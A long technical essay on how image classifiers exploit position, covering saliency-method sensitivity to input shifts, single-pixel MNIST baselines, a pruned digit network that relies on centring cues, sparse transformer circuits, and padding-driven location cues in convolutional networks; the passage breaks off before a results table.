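Suppose a first-layer unit computes w·x + b, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. If someone adds a shift m to the inputs, the weighted sum changes by w·m. Subtracting the same amount from the bias cancels the change exactly:

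w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the adjusted network gives each shifted image the same answer that the original gave the unshifted one. Kindermans and colleagues did this with a multilayer perceptron trained on MNIST. The original network received pixels between 0 and 1, and the adjusted network received the same digits with pixels between −1 and 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

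Some heatmaps nevertheless changed. One method, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that pixel's value. In the two-pixel network above, the gradients are 5 and 6, so the scores are 5 × 1 = 5 and 6 × 0.5 = 3, the same as under layer-wise relevance propagation. The shift changes the pixel values but not the gradients, so the scores change.

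Suppose a model's output is the sum of two pixel scores, each the pixel's value times its weight. An inked pixel has value 1 and weight 3, and a blank pixel has value 0 and weight 2, so the scores are 3 and 0 and the output is 3. Subtracting 0.13, roughly the average pixel value in MNIST, from both inputs changes the scores to 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 and −0.13 × 2 = −0.26, which sum to 2.35. Adding a bias of 0.13 × (3 + 2) = 0.65 restores the output to 3. The blank pixel now appears to count against the class, although the model's behaviour is the same.

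For the 7, the effect is reversed. If a pixel in the top rows has a weight of −2, because ink there counts against a 7, a blank pixel scores 0 before the shift and +0.26 after it. Only the heatmap made after the shift would show the empty band above the 7 as evidence for the class. Subtracting the average from the pixels can therefore determine whether a heatmap reveals this positional cue.

Whether a method is vulnerable depends on what it compares the image with. Kindermans and colleagues found that plain gradients did not change, since they describe only the network's sensitivity, but layer-wise relevance propagation did. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. Its results changed when the reference was a grid of zeros, but not when it was the darkest pixel value in the dataset, because that value shifts along with the images.

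That remedy works only when the shift is the same for every pixel. In a second experiment, Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat and calculated the shift that would make gradient times input show the cat as the explanation for a digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. They corrected the bias as before, and the network's predictions stayed the same, but a cat appeared in the heatmaps of several methods, including integrated gradients with either reference. One method, PatternAttribution, was unaffected by all of these shifts because it takes its reference from how the data vary, which adding a constant doesn't change.

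Kindermans and colleagues treat the changed heatmaps as errors, but some of them arguably show different things. With blank paper at 0, a heatmap shows what the ink contributed, and with average grey at 0, it shows what each pixel's departure from average contributed. Both can be reasonable, but someone looking at a finished heatmap can't tell which of these it shows. The evidence that the classifier used the horse tag doesn't depend on such a choice, because removing the tag and pasting it in changed the classifier's decisions.

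### Shortcut learning as a common name

By 2020 researchers had described many such cases under various names, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues argued that these cases had a common cause and grouped them under the term "shortcut learning".

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut in contrast to the intended rule, which still works when the images differ systematically from the training data. They acknowledge that people decide which rule is intended. Denker and colleagues, for instance, had wanted their zip code reader to use the positions of strokes.

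They also give a reason why a network might stop at a shortcut. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, does little to drive further learning once a network has found a simple feature that predicts the label. If the blank rows identify most of the 7s, training does less to make the network learn about the bar. Adding more data rarely helps, because the new data usually contains the same regularity.

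To test for shortcuts, they recommend images that differ clearly from the training data, still have an obvious right answer, and are difficult for current models. Shifted digits certainly meet the second condition, since moving a 7 doesn't change which digit it is.

Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's rule to prefer a shortcut over a high-level ability when explaining a success. One way to apply their version is to build a baseline that cannot have the ability and see how well it does. They mention programs that answered questions about a film without access to it, and others that judged arguments by single cue words. If such a program does surprisingly well, a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence of understanding films or arguments.

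### Telling digits apart by one pixel

An especially crude baseline of this kind for MNIST looks at a single pixel. The data scientist David Robinson, posting as dgrtwo, published the code for it as *Comparing pairs of MNIST digits based on one pixel* (2017). For every pair of digits from 0 to 4, the script calculates how reliably the darkness of each pixel separates the two. It uses one image in twenty and plots the results without printing the numbers.

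Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) spread the idea with *Fashion-MNIST*, a replacement for MNIST made from pictures of clothing. They linked to Robinson's script on the dataset's web page as a reason to consider MNIST too easy, saying that most pairs of digits could be told apart "pretty well by just one pixel".

*Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) later measured how well a single pixel can separate two classes. For each pair, it fitted a simple classifier (logistic regression) to every pixel separately, kept the pixel that did best on the training images, and tested it on new images, where guessing would be right half the time.

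| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest pair | 0 and 1: 99% | trouser and sneaker: 99% |
| Hardest pair | 3 and 5: 76% | coat and shirt: 67% |
| Pairs with at least 90% accuracy, out of 45 | 15 | 33 |

One pixel is therefore enough to separate a third of the digit pairs with at least 90% accuracy. The share is even higher for pairs of clothing classes in Fashion-MNIST, which makes this result a poor argument for replacing MNIST. Fashion-MNIST is still harder when a classifier has to choose among all ten classes. The best support vector machine that Xiao and colleagues tested on each dataset correctly classified 89.7% of the clothes and 97.8% of the digits.

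One pixel in the middle of the frame can separate a 0 from a 1. *Exploring handwritten digit classification*, a post on Robinson's blog Variance Explained, shows the average image of each digit. The middle pixels are usually dark in a 1 and blank in a 0, where they fall inside the hole. One pixel can separate the two digits only because centring puts the hole of nearly every 0 in the same place.

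Suppose instead that a program shifted each digit by a random amount, wrapping any ink that left one side of the frame around to the other. Every pixel would then have the same chance of being inked, about 15% (120/784) for a 0 with 120 inked pixels and about 5% for a 1 with 40. The best rule for any single pixel would be to answer 0 if it is inked and 1 if it is blank. If the two digits were equally common, that rule would be right about 55% of the time, so almost all of the 99% accuracy comes from knowing which pixel to check.

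Still, the hole in a 0 is a real feature of the digit, and centring brings it to a predictable place, as bounding-box centring would too. Fashion-MNIST in effect uses bounding-box centring, since each picture was trimmed to the garment, scaled so that its longer side was 28 pixels, and placed in the middle of the frame. Single pixels work very well there. A successful one-pixel baseline shows that position carries a lot of information about the class, but it can't show whether that information comes from aligning real shapes or from something that depends on centring by ink, such as the blank rows above a 7.

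The single-pixel baseline limits what a good score can show. A network that separates 0s from 1s with 99% accuracy may have learned nothing about round shapes. The same accuracy on 3s and 5s would be more informative, because no single pixel separates those digits nearly as well. On MNIST, only three pairs reach 95% with one pixel: 0 and 1, 0 and 4, and 1 and 8. A single pixel at the foot of the 7 perfectly separates an idealised 1 from an idealised 7, but one pixel isn't enough to reach 95% on real handwriting.

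## A pruned digit network that tells 7 from 1 by how low the ink reaches, 2020

The one-pixel results show what a classifier could do with position on MNIST, but finding out what a particular network does requires looking inside it. Böhm, Kirk and Gavenčiak did this in the 2020 LessWrong post that the puzzle about the blank rows above the 7 came from. They wanted to know whether sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, are easier to interpret. A drawing of the computation can omit the zero weights, so it might fit on a screen if few enough weights remain.

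### Pruning a network until someone can draw it

Their network had 26,432 weights, plus 74 biases that they did not prune. To remove weights, they used a procedure that Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had published in 2018. It trains the network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the others to their initial values, and trains again. According to Frankle and Carbin's "lottery ticket hypothesis", the smaller network can then learn as well as the full one.

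With only 539 weights left, about 2%, the network still classified 90.5% of the test digits correctly, down from more than 95% before pruning. Böhm and colleagues drew it as a graph, with inputs and operations as vertices and edges showing which fed into which. The graph had 963 vertices and 1,173 edges, and they could learn little from it.

They therefore drew the weights of each first-layer unit as a picture, with positive weights in green, negative in red and zero in grey, and kept the graph for the later steps. They also drew a separate graph for each digit's output, leaving out everything that didn't feed it. Some of the pictures showed recognisable shapes and others looked like scattered pixels, but the graphs of the later steps were still tangled.

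Pruning the first layer had gained Böhm and colleagues little, because a picture is not much harder to read when more of its pixels are coloured. In a second version, they left that layer whole and pruned only the two after it, which ended up several times smaller than before. This network classified 93.5% of the digits correctly. It was much easier to follow, even though it kept about 95% of the original weights because the first layer has 784 × 32 = 25,088 of them. Böhm and colleagues concluded that the number of weights is probably not the best measure of how interpretable a network is.

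The approach worked badly on a convolutional network. After pruning to 187 weights, the network was only 80% accurate, and its graph for the 7 alone still had 1,659 vertices, because a convolutional layer adds vertices at every position where it applies its grid of weights. The drawings are therefore readable mainly for networks that give each pixel its own weight, which are also the most likely to pick up a positional cue.

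### What the drawings showed

Böhm and colleagues followed six randomly chosen test digits through the network, drawing thicker lines for larger values. A 1 got a low score for 0 largely because of a single unit that detects ink in the middle of the frame. A 6 triggered some of the units that count towards a 0, but the ink in its middle outweighed them. This fits the one-pixel results, in which the hole in a 0 also identified it.

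In the second version, the logit for 2 was the same for every image, so the network had no 2 detector to find. It classified an image as a 2 when the other nine logits all fell below that constant. Having a constant logit limits the network little, because only the differences between logits affect the answer. Subtracting the logit for 2 from all ten would leave every classification unchanged and fix the logit for 2 at zero.

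Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for an AI alignment newsletter, noted that this constant was −2.39. Shah liked the method because it shows exactly what a network computes, without leaving out details or rationalising, but did not expect it to scale to larger models. Shah then looked at the pictures for the 7, a digit picked more or less arbitrarily, and was a bit surprised that they seemed to require the top few rows of the frame to be blank.

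### Why ink near the bottom rules out a 1

A reader who had worked through one of the interactive drawings explained the blank rows in a comment under the post. The reader had noticed that the network identifies a digit mostly by ruling out the others. Two first-layer units act as "not-a-0" detectors because they respond to ink in the centre, near the corners or at the extreme edges, where a 0 has none. Two other units mainly give evidence against a 9, and three against a 4.

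A not-a-4 detector differs from a 4 detector with a negative weight. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so when the ink looks like a 4, the not-a-4 unit outputs zero and does not change the score for 4. The unit can lower that score a lot but cannot raise it. A digit can therefore get the highest score because no unit has lowered it.

Two units of this kind feed the output for 1. When the reader selected the example 7, both responded strongly to the very bottom of its stem, and that response separated it from a 1. A 1 can be as tall as a 7, so it isn't obvious why ink near the bottom should rule out a 1. The commenter attributed the effect to centre-of-mass centring, which pushes the top-heavy 7 down towards the bottom edge but hardly moves a 1.

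The comment gives a similar account of 2 and 3. A not-a-3 unit reacted strongly to the tail of the example 2, which extends to the right. Most of the ink in a 3 is near its right-hand side, so centring moves the 3 left and keeps it out of the area the tail reaches.

Suppose both digits are 12 columns wide. The ink of the 2 is balanced about the middle of its box, while the ink of the 3 is centred, on average, two columns to the right of the middle. Centring by ink puts the 2 in columns 8 to 19 and the 3 in columns 6 to 17, so ink in column 18 or 19 rules out the 3.

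The 7 was an exception to the pattern of elimination because the network had a unit for it. That unit relied mostly on the absence of ink near the top and, to a lesser extent, in the lower right corner. The blank band that surprised Shah and the low foot that rules out a 1 therefore both result from the same downward shift.

The commenter concluded that another kind of preprocessing, such as bounding-box centring, would require a very different strategy. They also concluded that the network can succeed without most of what people consider the key features of digits, such as whether lines are straight or curved and how they connect. It can instead use how far each digit extends from its centre of mass in various directions. The commenter suspected that a network with so few layers and no convolution might only be able to use such simple cues.

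### Testing the explanation

Shifting the digits up and down could test this without any new training. In the idealised example, the foot of the 7 reaches three rows lower than the foot of the 1. If the comment is right, a 1 moved three rows down should trigger the two not-a-1 units, but a 1 moved three rows up should not, unless those units also respond to ink near the top. A network that compared each image with a template of a whole 1 would also do worse on shifted digits, but about equally in both directions.

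Recentring the test digits by bounding box would lift the 7 by three rows and leave the 1 where it is. The trained network should then mistake some 7s for 1s, but not many more 1s for 7s.

Editing individual digit images would be a stricter test. Someone could erase the bar of a 7 and leave the stem, so that a person would see a 1. The network should still score 7 above 1 if it relies on blank rows at the top and ink near the bottom, but it should change its answer if it relies on the bar.

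Retraining on digits centred by bounding box should remove the vertical cue but might only weaken the cue that separates 2 from 3. MNIST scaling makes most digits equally tall but not equally wide, so a 2 with a long tail could still reach further right than a 3. If the 2 is 16 columns wide and the 3 is 12, they end in columns 21 and 19.

In the new pictures from this test, the outer rows would mostly show the random values that the weights started with, because training does not normally change a weight whose pixel is blank in every image. A viewer could easily mistake these values for evidence. They can't explain the band that Shah saw, though, since random values would be a mix of positive and negative.

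Nobody reports a retraining test in the discussion under the post, and other explanations remain possible. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg later suspected that large weights near the edge of the frame came from overfitting to a few unusual digits. That could account for the band above the 7, since weights there affect only the few images with ink that high. Overfitting explains the foot of the 7 less well, because the units reacted to a randomly chosen test digit. But the units may have reacted to the foot's column as much as to its row, and bounding-box centring would not remove the column cue.

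The not-a-1 units could also be rough templates, negative versions of a whole 1, in which the bottom rows have no special role. Anthropic's team found such templates in its own networks. It reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that it had hoped to see an "elbow", a point beyond which adding features no longer improved the reconstruction much, but didn't find one. An elbow might have shown that the features were real. Even if the units were templates, centring would still matter, since a 1 has no ink in the bottom rows only because the program put it higher up.

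Centring most likely explains why ink near the bottom counts against a 1, because it predicts the direction of the effect for two pairs of digits and for the top of the 7. But this evidence comes from one trained network and a few example images.

### Is the cue spurious?

The program lowers the foot of a 7 because the digit's shape is top-heavy, so the low foot partly reflects a real feature of 7s. But it would vanish if someone centred the digits differently, which is a reason to call it a spurious cue.

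The low foot of the 7 does not fit the usual statistical definition of a spurious correlation well. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye and colleagues (2024), describes such a correlation as coincidental or confounded by an external variable, and its formal definition requires that the spurious attribute not predict the class. The low foot is no coincidence, since it would appear in any new collection of 7s processed by the same program. It also predicts the class, through the shape of the digit.

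One could instead ask whether the relationship is causal. A popular test, which Bell and Wang (2024) describe in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, is whether changing one variable also changes the other. If someone rewrites a 1 as a 7 and runs the program again, the foot moves down. By this test the correlation is causal, but only in one direction, because moving a 1 down the frame doesn't make it a 7.

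Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers rarely rely on causal definitions. In a first round of 65 papers, they found four practical reasons researchers object to a correlation: it may be irrelevant to the task, fail on unseen data, differ from what a person would use, or cause social or ethical harm.

Whether the centring cue counts as a shortcut depends on the criterion. Top-heaviness is relevant to recognising a 7, but the row number is not. The cue works on unseen MNIST digits but should fail on digits centred in another way. A person would clearly not use it. It does no harm on a benchmark, but a zip-code reader that relied on it could misdirect letters if someone replaced the centring program.

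Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, suggests a position between these. Adversarial examples are images altered so that a network misclassifies them. Earlier experiments had found that networks trained only on such images also did well on new natural images, so the odd features in them had to carry real information about the classes. Buckner argues that these features could still be artefacts, like lens flares, which can help with prediction even though scientists usually treat them as obstacles to understanding. A flare depends on both the light source and the lens, much as the position of a 7's foot depends on both the digit and the centring program.

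The cue is best described as a measure of top-heaviness that the preprocessing program produces and the network uses. It holds as long as every digit goes through the same program, and stating that condition matters more than deciding whether to call the cue spurious. It is still a shortcut if the intended task is to recognise a 7 anywhere in the frame, though designers who want a network to use location may not intend that task.

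All three errors of interpretation are easy to make with this network. Shah avoided mistaking a property of the dataset for a property of the digits by describing only what the network seemed to require. The surprise was a useful sign that something about the network needed explaining.

The program that centred the digits did the averaging, so the centring explanation does not show that the network understands, as a person might, that 7s are top-heavy, though it can tempt someone to think so.

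Labels such as "not-a-1 detector" are too general if taken literally. Such a unit detects ink where the program never puts a 1, and it might well respond to a 1 shifted down. The commenter used some of these names only loosely, but people can easily keep using such a name and forget the condition attached to it.

### Sparse language models and unfaithful circuits

Five years later, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

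For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes (units and channels) that could still do the task when all other nodes were frozen at their average activation. At equal loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. The circuit for choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

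Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. A nested list opens with two brackets and a flat list with one, so after ten tokens (pieces of text) the averages are 0.2 and 0.1. But after 40 tokens the nested list's average is 0.05, lower than the flat list's 0.1 after ten tokens.

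Gao and colleagues used this reading to predict mistakes, a step missing from the discussion of the digit network. When they made the nested list very long, the full model, with no nodes frozen, closed it with only one bracket. When they put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. Making the list longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so the shortcut was not limited to sparse models.

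These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, so the method can't simply replace ordinary training. Gao and colleagues also warned that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful, meaning it works the way the full model does.

In 2026 Jacob Drori found several ways such circuits could be unfaithful. Drori trained similar models and mostly confirmed that sparse ones have smaller circuits. But the search could also find a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.

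In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences about two people of opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on these sentences. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun. A person reading such a circuit would find a shortcut that the full model did not depend on.

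Drori set the deleted nodes to zero rather than to their average values because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful. The results are evidence against the search procedure, but they don't settle whether training sparse models is worthwhile.

The drawings of the digit network don't have this problem. They include every remaining weight that affects an output, so they are faithful to the pruned network. But that network was retrained after pruning, and nobody has shown that the original network, with all 26,432 weights, also used the foot of the 7.

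Pruning may also leave a network's decisions as complicated as before. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned image classifiers trained on ImageNet and compared the circuits for 100 classes. Removing 70% of the weights left the circuits with about a third as many, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. The circuits contained slightly more nodes, 15.6% to 15.8% of the total compared with 15.0% before pruning.

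Zhang made the comparison stricter by guarding against a fault that Drori had also described. Transformers rescale their activations at many points, so when a search deletes most of the nodes, the rescaling amplifies those that remain. A few nodes can then seem sufficient for a task that needs many. Without a limit on this amplification, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the dense model's.

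Zhang also checked that the dense model's circuits contained what each class depended on. After pruning 70% of the weights without retraining, Zhang restored only the deleted weights in one class's circuit and measured how far the model recovered on that class. Across the 100 classes, this undid 93% of the damage under one pruning method and 81% under another. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Pruning had reduced accuracy on the American alligator class from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in that class's circuit returned it to 92%.

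## Convolutional networks turn out to know where objects are, 2020 to 2025

The commenter who explained the pruned digit network suspected that it relied on such simple cues partly because it had no convolutional layers. Many people believe that convolution guards against positional cues. Geirhos and colleagues said so in their 2020 footnote, and Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, still describe it as a widespread assumption. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), supports it with a demonstration in which a convolutional network trained on simple shapes near the middle of the frame recognises them in the corners with no loss of accuracy.

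The demonstration works because of how that network ends, and many other convolutional networks do much worse when objects move.

### Equivariance and invariance

An operation is equivariant to shifts if moving the input moves the output by the same amount. It is invariant if moving the input leaves the output unchanged. If f is the operation, g the shift and A the image, equivariance means

f(g(A)) = g(f(A)),

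and invariance means

f(g(A)) = f(A).

A convolutional layer is at best equivariant. When a 7 moves two rows down, a filter (the layer's sliding grid of weights) still responds to the corner of the 7, but two rows lower. The output therefore keeps the position, and a later step has to discard it.

Older networks such as LeNet-5 keep positional information. They pass the map of responses to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every place and can use position as a perceptron can. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues consider these layers the main cause of sensitivity to shifts. Many newer networks use global pooling, which reduces each filter's map to its average or maximum. The textbook's network takes the maximum, which should preserve whether a shape is present but not where it is.

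### How the edge of the frame marks position

A filter centred on the outermost pixels extends past the edge of the image. Most networks fill the missing places with zeros, which is called zero padding. For example, a filter of three ones can be applied to a row of five pixels, all 1. In the middle the weighted sum is 3, but at each end one of the three numbers is a padding zero, so the sum is 2. The output is 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, which marks the ends of the row even though the input is the same everywhere.

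Further layers carry the mark inward. With seven ones and the same filter at every layer, the outputs are

- 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 after one layer,
- 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 after two,
- 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 after three.

By then each value reveals how far its pixel is from the nearest end.

A blank margin like the one around MNIST digits makes the image edge undetectable only at the first layer, where blank pixels and padding are both 0. If that layer adds a constant of 1, the blank pixels become 1, but the next layer's padding is still 0. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (Szabó and Horváth, 2023) points out that padding is zero at every layer, while black areas of the image need not stay zero.

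Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks can use the image boundary to detect where an object is. Their simplest network, with one 5 by 5 filter and global max pooling, perfectly classified whether an identical patch lay at the top left or the bottom right. A filter whose only non-zero weight is in a corner can do this, because it shifts the image two pixels diagonally. A single inked pixel in one corner of the frame is shifted out, while one in the opposite corner stays, so the maximum differs.

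They then measured how far from the edge this works. They shrank ImageNet photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, placed them at the top left or bottom right of a black square, and added wider and wider black borders. ResNet-18, a common medium-sized network, could still learn to tell the two positions apart with a border of 128 pixels. The usual ImageNet input is 224 pixels wide, so no pixel in it is more than 112 from an edge. Networks with frozen ImageNet weights could also tell the positions apart, but only with narrower borders.

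In another experiment, the network had to tell whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one, regardless of where the pair appeared in the image. In training, pairs with red on the left were always near the top and pairs with red on the right were always near the bottom. Kayhan and van Gemert tested the network on new images with the same arrangement and on images with the heights swapped.

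| Treatment of the edge | Same arrangement | Swapped heights |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Wrap-around padding fills the positions beyond the image's edge with pixels from the opposite side. Full convolution adds enough zeros for every filter weight to pass over every pixel. With either method, the network did not use height and had to learn the colour order, which it did imperfectly. With zero padding, it used height almost exclusively, although it had global pooling and the colour order was available.

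### Reading position out of a trained network

Kayhan and van Gemert had built location into their tasks. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, looked for position information in networks that other people had trained to recognise photographs. They froze the weights and trained a small read-out layer to turn the networks' internal responses into a fixed picture, such as a gradient that brightens from left to right, whatever the input. The read-out layer had no padding of its own, so it could succeed only if the responses contained position information.

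On ordinary photographs, the read-out's output had a correlation with the correct gradient of 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, two widely used networks. Without a network in front of it, the read-out reached 0.01. With the networks, it did as well or better on entirely black images, where information about position could only come from how the network treats the edge. In VGG16, the correlation also rose with depth, from 0.10 for the first group of layers to 0.66 for the last, as expected, since the edge's influence spreads further with each layer.

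Islam and colleagues found that networks without padding do not encode position, whereas in Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment those networks relied on location completely. The two groups tested different things. Without padding, the row of five ones becomes 3, 3, 3, so a read-out can't get position from it. But the filter covers each end pixel only once and the middle pixel three times, so an object near the edge contributes less to the pooled result. Full convolution gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, from which a read-out can easily find the ends, although every pixel contributes equally to the pooled result.

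Even global pooling can preserve information about position. Each filter in a layer produces its own map, called a channel. Pooling turns each channel into one number but keeps the channels in order. If one filter responds only near the left edge, its number still shows whether something was there.

The same group tested this in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021). They placed small photographs from the ten-class benchmark CIFAR-10 in one cell of a black grid and trained ResNet-18 to identify the cell from the pooled numbers. It was right every time on grids of 9, 25 and 49 cells. When they shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4%. Shuffling reduced accuracy much less when the task was to name the object, from 82.6% to 73.6% on the smallest grid.

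These experiments show that position information is available inside convolutional networks, but a read-out can recover information that the classifier never uses. Shift tests are a more direct way to check whether the classifier uses position.

### Moving the digits

In *Restore Translation Using Equivariant Neural Networks*, Wang, Yu and Gao (2023) trained LeNet-5 on MNIST images enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels and shifted the test digits randomly, up to a limit.

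| Largest shift, in pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% |
| 1 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 95.4% |
| 3 | 87.1% |
| 4 | 76.6% |
| 5 | 62.9% |
| 6 | 51.3% |
| 7 | 41.1% |
| 8 | 35.7% |

Ink shifted off one side of the frame reappeared on the other, so some of the errors at larger shifts involve broken digits. A 7 that sits low in the frame would break after only a small downward shift. But when Wang and colleagues put another network in front of LeNet-5 to estimate and undo each shift, accuracy was 98.6% whatever the maximum shift. LeNet-5 itself had not changed, so it could read the digits once they were moved back into place.

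In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) compared shifts with 14 other ways of degrading the test digits, including blur, fog and noise. Shifts harmed their plain convolutional network most, cutting its accuracy from 99.2% to 56.3%. Further training on shifted digits raised its accuracy on them to 99.1%. Shifts also harmed a network trained on centre-cropped radar images of vehicles in *Deep Learning for Target Classification from SAR Imagery* (2017). A three-pixel shift cut its accuracy from 98.75% to less than 90%, but training on shifted copies kept it at about 98%.

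This is hard to see on the ordinary MNIST test. *Pixel-Translation-Equivariant Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks via Fourier Multiplexers* (2026) reports 99.15% accuracy for a convolutional network and 96.74% for a fully connected one on unshifted digits. The paper treats this gap as too small to show what convolution contributes, so it uses shifted digits for its main comparison.

Some networks still recognise objects that have moved. *TASTE* (2026) describes a convolutional network whose accuracy stayed the same when MNIST digits moved within a larger, 64 by 64 pixel frame. In *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation* (2020), a network with global average pooling recognised objects perfectly even after they had moved four times their own width.

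Pooling does not guarantee this, partly because many networks also pool within small windows on a fixed grid. Suppose a row of responses is 0, 3, 2, 0 and the network keeps the larger number in each pair. It gets 3 and 2, which average 2.5. If the row shifts one place to the right, it becomes 0, 0, 3, 2, and the network gets 0 and 3, which average 1.5. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute the remaining sensitivity of their own globally pooled networks to this effect, which disappears when the shift is a multiple of the window size.

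Szabó and Horváth's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of padding. They pasted MNIST digits onto photographs and trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel, to find and classify them. When the training digits lay near the centre and the test digits near the edges, the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) was about 16,000 times higher than on central test digits. When the positions were swapped, the loss only about doubled. A few confident mistakes can raise the loss enormously, so the networks did not necessarily make 16,000 times as many errors. The increase almost disappeared with wrap-around padding, and the digits were always wholly inside the frame, so zero padding was very probably the main cause.

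For LeNet-5, the fully connected layers are a more likely cause. These averages don't show whether the networks used the blank rows above a 7. Determining that would require separate results for each digit and direction.

### Learning to ignore position

Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained several small networks on centred MNIST digits and again on the same number of images with shifted copies among them, then measured how much each network's output changed when a digit moved. All of the networks were 98% to 99% accurate. The training images affected stability more than the architecture did, and every network trained with shifted copies was more stable than every network trained without them. Even a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, when trained with shifted copies, was more stable than deeper networks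 trained on centred digits.

The direction of the training shifts also matters. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that training a network on digits shifted only horizontally or only vertically made it worse at handling shifts in the other direction.

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, asked whether a network could learn translation invariance as a general skill and apply it to new objects. They trained networks on 50×50-pixel images placed at the left of a black 224×224 canvas, then tested them on the same images elsewhere on the canvas, so any failure had to come from the change in position. VGG16 trained from scratch on handwritten letters was about 5% accurate across the canvas, while guessing among 26 letters would give 3.8%. It reached 84% when it was first trained on ImageNet.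 Of the seven architectures they tried, only DenseNet-121 did well on most datasets without pretraining.

Much simpler pretraining also worked. VGG16 first learned letters scattered over the whole canvas, then MNIST digits in one place only. It then recognised 96.8% of digits placed anywhere on the canvas, so it must have learned something general about position from the letters.

In another experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and always showed the same two letters in each. Although the training images covered the whole canvas, the network recognised letters only in their own areas, and it did not learn to recognise digits in new places either. The network could not have relied on location alone, since it still had to tell two letters apart in each area. But each letter appeared in only one area, so the network was never trained to recognise it elsewhere. Centred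 digits are an extreme version of this, with all ten classes in one area.

Further training can also make a network worse at recognising objects in different positions. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on images of three-dimensional objects placed across the canvas, then on the same kind of images in one place. Accuracy across the canvas dropped from at least 95% to about 80%.

### When a network should use location

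Kayhan and van Gemert write that location "*should* be exploited" if it truly discriminates between classes. Sofas, for example, tend to be at the bottom of photographs and sky at the top. Islam and colleagues likewise found that position helps a network label the parts of a scene but can hurt its ability to recognise textures.

They worry that a network trained on too little data will pick up spurious correlations. For example, most of the sofas in a small collection might happen to be on the left. In their experiments, full convolution made little difference on the whole of ImageNet, but with only 50 images per class it raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%. This is consistent with their concern, though the wider padding could have helped in other ways.

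The low foot of an MNIST 7 fits neither case very well. It isn't an accident of a small sample, but it stops helping to distinguish 7s from other digits once another program centres the digits.

### Photographs with the subject in the middle

Objects in photographs also tend to be centred even before preprocessing, because people usually point the camera at the subject. The standard procedure for testing an ImageNet classifier reinforces this tendency by resizing each photograph and keeping only the central square, which removes some of the outer area where off-centre objects would be.

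If objects of every class are centred, their position doesn't help a network tell the classes apart, but the network lacks training on objects elsewhere in the image. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that networks were still sensitive to small shifts even though random cropping had exposed them to shifted images in training. Their predictions were stable mainly when the object had a typical size and position.

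Szabó and Horváth took 100 ImageNet photographs from ten classes and shifted them, with wrap-around, until the object lay at the image boundary. VGG16 scored 70.8% on the ordinary test set but 7% on the shifted photographs. A version trained with wrap-around padding scored 66% on them. The sample was small and hand-made, and the shifts could leave a seam across the picture, which wrap-around padding may make less disruptive.

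Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, made a larger and better controlled test set, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They first measured how centred and how large the objects in each ImageNet class are. Objects in most classes are strongly centred, and the object fills about half of the image on average. Toyshops are the most centred and volleyballs the least, so position may carry a little information about the class.

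To build the test images, they cut each object out along its bounding box and had a program fill the hole with plausible background. They then pasted the object back at one of three sizes, either in the centre or in the top right corner, on its own background or on one from another image. These are the results for ResNet-50, which scored 80.2% on the original photographs:

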